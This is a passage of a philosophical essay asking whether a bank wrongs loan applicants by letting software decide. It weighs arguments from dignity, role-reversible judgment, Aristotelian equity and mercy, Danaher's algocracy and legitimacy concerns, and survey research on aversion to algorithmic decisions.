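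The argument would also rule out practices that hardly anyone finds demeaning. A cash machine refuses a withdrawal when the account is empty, as a bank teller used to. Life insurers set premiums using mortality tables, which show how many people die at each age, and applying a table to a customer doesn't involve recognising her as a person. (Whether it involves treating her as an individual is a separate question.) If it is an insult to Tom to be refused by software, it must be equally insulting to the woman who is approved by it a minute later.

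A defender could reply that refusals are different because we owe a justification to people we turn away. That seems right, but the complaint then becomes a demand for reasons, which Tom's letter and appeal already meet.

A better version of the argument is that, by using software, the bank may be showing Tom that he isn't worth five minutes of anyone's time. But what a practice expresses depends on the circumstances. Tom can't infer much about what the bank thinks of him if it uses software for all its customers, including the richest. If the rich get a personal banker while people like him get software, he has better grounds to take offence, though his complaint is then about inequality.

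Impersonal treatment can also be a form of respect. In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber wrote that bureaucracy works "without regard for persons", with officials applying rules without love or hatred. He had serious misgivings about where this would lead, but he connected it with the demand for equality before the law, since an official who ignores who people are can't favour his friends. Personal attention can be disrespectful, as it was when the department-store staff noted that a customer looked "seedy".

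Some people may also find it less embarrassing to discuss their debts with a machine. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had an on-screen character ask people personal questions. Participants who believed the character was automated were less afraid to disclose things about themselves than those who believed a person was controlling it.

The dignity argument is much stronger for weapons than for loans. A soldier's ability to see an enemy as a person matters because he can choose not to fire, and a killing can't be reversed. The clerk has no such choice, and Tom can appeal or try another bank.

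### Changing places with the judge

Unlike the software, the clerk might need a loan herself one day. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that this kind of difference matters a great deal in law, because in a democracy a judge should be someone who could stand in the defendant's place. A judge who knows this will think "there but for the grace of god", and citizens who judge one another in this way are governing themselves. They argue that judgment by a machine is not self-rule, since a machine is never a defendant, and suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

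Some people object to delegation on principle, and better software would not answer that objection. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson hold that some kinds of robotic judging "simply should not occur".

Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members are ordinary citizens and could one day be on trial themselves. The argument fits a bank much less well. Citizens do not govern themselves by deciding on one another's loans, and bankers often couldn't change places with their customers. A rich banker will never need to borrow £12,000, and a male loan officer will never apply for a mortgage while on maternity leave. Nobody thinks life insurers should stop using mortality tables because a table, unlike a customer, cannot die.

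*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) questions the argument even for courts. On this view, role reversal is valuable because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. Role reversal could then be necessary for human judges but not for AI judges. For example, a human judge who might face the same treatment has a reason not to be careless or contemptuous, but Tom's software doesn't need that reason because it feels no contempt.

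People who write the rules for loans or insurance need the restraint of knowing that they could end up in an applicant's place. An executive who sets a harsh limit for loans she will never need lacks this restraint, whether a clerk or software applies the limit. Making executives subject to their own rules would therefore help applicants more than replacing the software with a clerk. A health insurer could do this by putting its executives on the same plan as its customers, with the same software reviewing their claims.

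The argument may well still hold for juries, where taking turns at judging could be part of what makes citizens equal, but it doesn't show that a bank owes Tom a decision by someone who might one day need a loan.

### Equity and mercy

The electrician's hospital stay raises an older worry about rules. In book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that laws have to be general, but some cases differ from those the lawmaker had in mind. He thought justice then required someone to correct the law by deciding as the lawmaker would have if he had known about the case. Aristotle called this equity, and compared it to the lead rulers that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

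This gives us an argument against delegation. Any fixed rule will give the wrong result in some cases, justice requires someone to correct those results, and software that only applies the rule can't correct them. So a bank that relies on such software alone will sometimes treat people unjustly, however carefully it wrote the rule. The electrician, who missed payments only because she was ill, is one of these people. Aristotle's equitable judge would respond to the reasons behind the rule, which is roughly what the tracking condition of meaningful human control requires.

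The argument is sound, but it doesn't distinguish Tom's case from Maya's, because the clerk can't bend the rule either. Both refusals are correct, so neither applicant needs an exception, and if one did, the manager who hears appeals could make it. Equity therefore gives every applicant a claim to an appeal before someone who can make exceptions, whether a person or a machine first applied the rule.

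Machines may also be able to make exceptions. An agent built on a language model can read the electrician's letter about the hospital and assess what the bank would have wanted if it had known. The agent might do this badly, for instance by accepting every claim of hardship. The bank can test for that, and it should test its managers too, since people often fail by the same standards, as Huq argues about government officials.

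Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that role reversal makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. They see this as a reason to keep people in charge of some judgments even if machines become better by every practical measure.

Mercy is different from equity. The electrician argues that her missed payments don't mean what they usually mean, so the correct decision would be in her favour. A borrower who gambled away his loan and asks the bank to forgive the debt has no such argument. He is asking the bank to give up money it has a right to collect. A bank could program software to cancel one bad debt in every hundred, but that wouldn't be mercy, because chance would decide whose debt was cancelled.

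Even if Henderson and Brennan-Marquez are right, nobody is entitled to mercy. If the gambler were entitled to forgiveness, the bank would be giving him his due, not showing him mercy. So the bank didn't wrong Tom by refusing him without mercy. We might still want lenders and courts to keep some people with the power to forgive, because the world would be harsh if everyone always collected everything they were owed. These people needn't handle every case. When lenders offered payment holidays in 2020, people decided to let borrowers stop paying for a while, and software could then apply that decision to millions of accounts.

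### Legitimacy

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), is concerned less with any one decision than with what happens when algorithms organise a large number of them. He contrasts this "algocracy" with a market, where prices shape what people do, and a bureaucracy, where laws and regulations do. In practice the three often overlap. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must let people take part in them and understand them.
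2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits people's ability to do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of the procedures.

Danaher models this on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts. Estlund thinks that even if a wise minority made better decisions, its authority would have to rest on reasons everyone else could understand. Danaher applies the same standard to machines that decide better than we do. He gives the example of Amazon warehouses where an algorithm assigns each item to wherever there is space on a shelf. The system is efficient, and the workers understand its purpose, but they can't find anything without it.

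He thinks it isn't enough for people to know what a system is for, such as catching tax evaders. They must also be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though they don't need every technical detail. Tom can do this easily, since he knows the rule and his own figure. An applicant whose score fell because of a font on her phone can't do it unless the lender tells her about the font, and even then she may struggle to see why it matters.

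Danaher's argument is about public decisions backed by coercion. It doesn't cover Tom's case, because a bank doesn't coerce him by refusing to lend to him. But SCHUFA scores people who never chose to deal with it, and a low score can keep them from getting a loan almost anywhere. SCHUFA's power is close enough to public power that some of the argument applies to it.

A common reply is that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues ask whether this is a double standard. We normally accept a loan officer's stated reasons, even though they may be rationalisations. Auditors can test a model more easily than an officer. But in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (2024), Dowding and Taylor point out that disclosing a program's code and data explains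 its decisions only if the program is fairly simple. Even the designers of a complex machine-learning model don't know exactly how it works.

Sometimes a stricter standard for machines is fair. An officer with a strange prejudice may affect a few hundred applicants, while a faulty model can affect millions, so it makes sense to check the model more thoroughly. We are also better at guessing what a person may have overlooked than what a machine may have, because we tend to overlook the same things as other people. These are good reasons to set stricter conditions for machines, but not to rule them out.

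The requirement that people take part in the procedure is harder to meet. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, complains that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who operates the system. For Ji, the central question is whether the person on the receiving end can understand, question and reshape the decision. An appeal only partly allows this, because Tom can ask whether the bank applied its rule correctly but not whether half of his income is a sensible limit. To change the limit, he would have to persuade the bank or a regulator, and so would Maya.

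Danaher thinks algorithmic systems can produce better results and may treat people more fairly, so resisting these systems has a moral downside, and he doesn't conclude that governments should give them up. He is pessimistic because it is hard to keep people involved. Companies and governments keep their methods secret, machine-learning models are difficult to interpret, and programmers build new algorithms on top of old ones until nobody can easily follow the whole.

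This gradual loss of understanding would not show up in a comparison of two applicants. The clerk can't change Maya's result, but she knows what the bank is doing. If the rule were cruel, she could object, resign or call a journalist. The public learned how Cigna's doctors signed refusals partly because former employees described the process to ProPublica. A bank that replaces all its clerks with software also loses these potential witnesses.

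Software can leave better evidence than a clerk's memory because it can record every decision exactly. But the company controls the records, and outsiders may see them only if a court or regulator orders the company to release them. Society can make up for the loss of human witnesses by requiring companies to keep such records and let independent auditors read them. As with equity, this is a condition on delegation that a bank can meet.

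None of these arguments identifies a wrong that the bank does to Tom but not to Maya. The arguments from dignity and role reversal come closest to an objection in principle, but they are convincing mainly for killing and criminal trials. The arguments from equity and legitimacy apply to banks and insurers, but also to human bureaucracies.

### What public attitudes can prove

Many people will still feel that Tom has lost something. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray investigated this feeling in nine studies for *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). Participants disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. The dislike was linked to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel, which is close to Véliz's view. Some changes, such as limiting the machine to advice, showed promise, but the aversion was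 hard to eliminate.

The finding about good outcomes suggests that people object to more than bad results. It isn't conclusive, because someone who hears that a machine made one good decision may still expect it to get the next one wrong.

People seem to feel the same about courts. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, David Lat mentions research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges, a difference known as the human-AI fairness gap. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia also found this gap in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), but it shrank when the AI judge gave people a hearing and made its decisions easier to interpret. Some of the aversion may therefore come from assuming that machines won't hear people out or explain their decisions.

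The research closest to Tom's case is *Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), in which Gizem Yalcin and colleagues studied how people react when a company accepts or rejects their application. People were less pleased to be accepted by an algorithm than by a person. For rejections, it made less difference who had decided. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to take credit for a human's approval than for an algorithm's, but can blame a rejection on something other than themselves whoever decides. If being refused by a machine were a special indignity, we would expect the decision-maker to matter more for rejections than for acceptances.

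People can also react too weakly to real wrongs. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman and colleagues found that people felt less outrage at biased hiring when an algorithm was responsible, because they were less likely to think it had prejudiced motives. Yet women who miss out on a job because of bias are harmed just as much when an algorithm is responsible.

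The law professor Tal Zarsky, whom Danaher quotes, suggests that the unease about automation may come from a privileged majority that prefers human officials because it can rely on them to be biased in its favour. This is speculation, and Danaher does not endorse it, but it is a reason to ask whose aversion a survey has measured.

Attitudes also change. According to the sociologist Viviana Zelizer's *Morals and Markets* (1979), many Americans in the early nineteenth century thought life insurance was sacrilegious because it put a price on death. Later generations came to see it as something a responsible parent buys.

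So public aversion, or its absence, can't settle whether delegation is wrong, but aversion is good evidence of other things that matter. If people feel humiliated when software refuses them, that harms them, even if no argument justifies the feeling. They may also be less likely to appeal or to accept the result. And if the complaint is that automation sends an insulting message, it matters how people take it. A bank could respond by letting applicants choose who handles their case. Tom could then choose a clerk, but he would wait three days and the clerk would have to give him the same answer.
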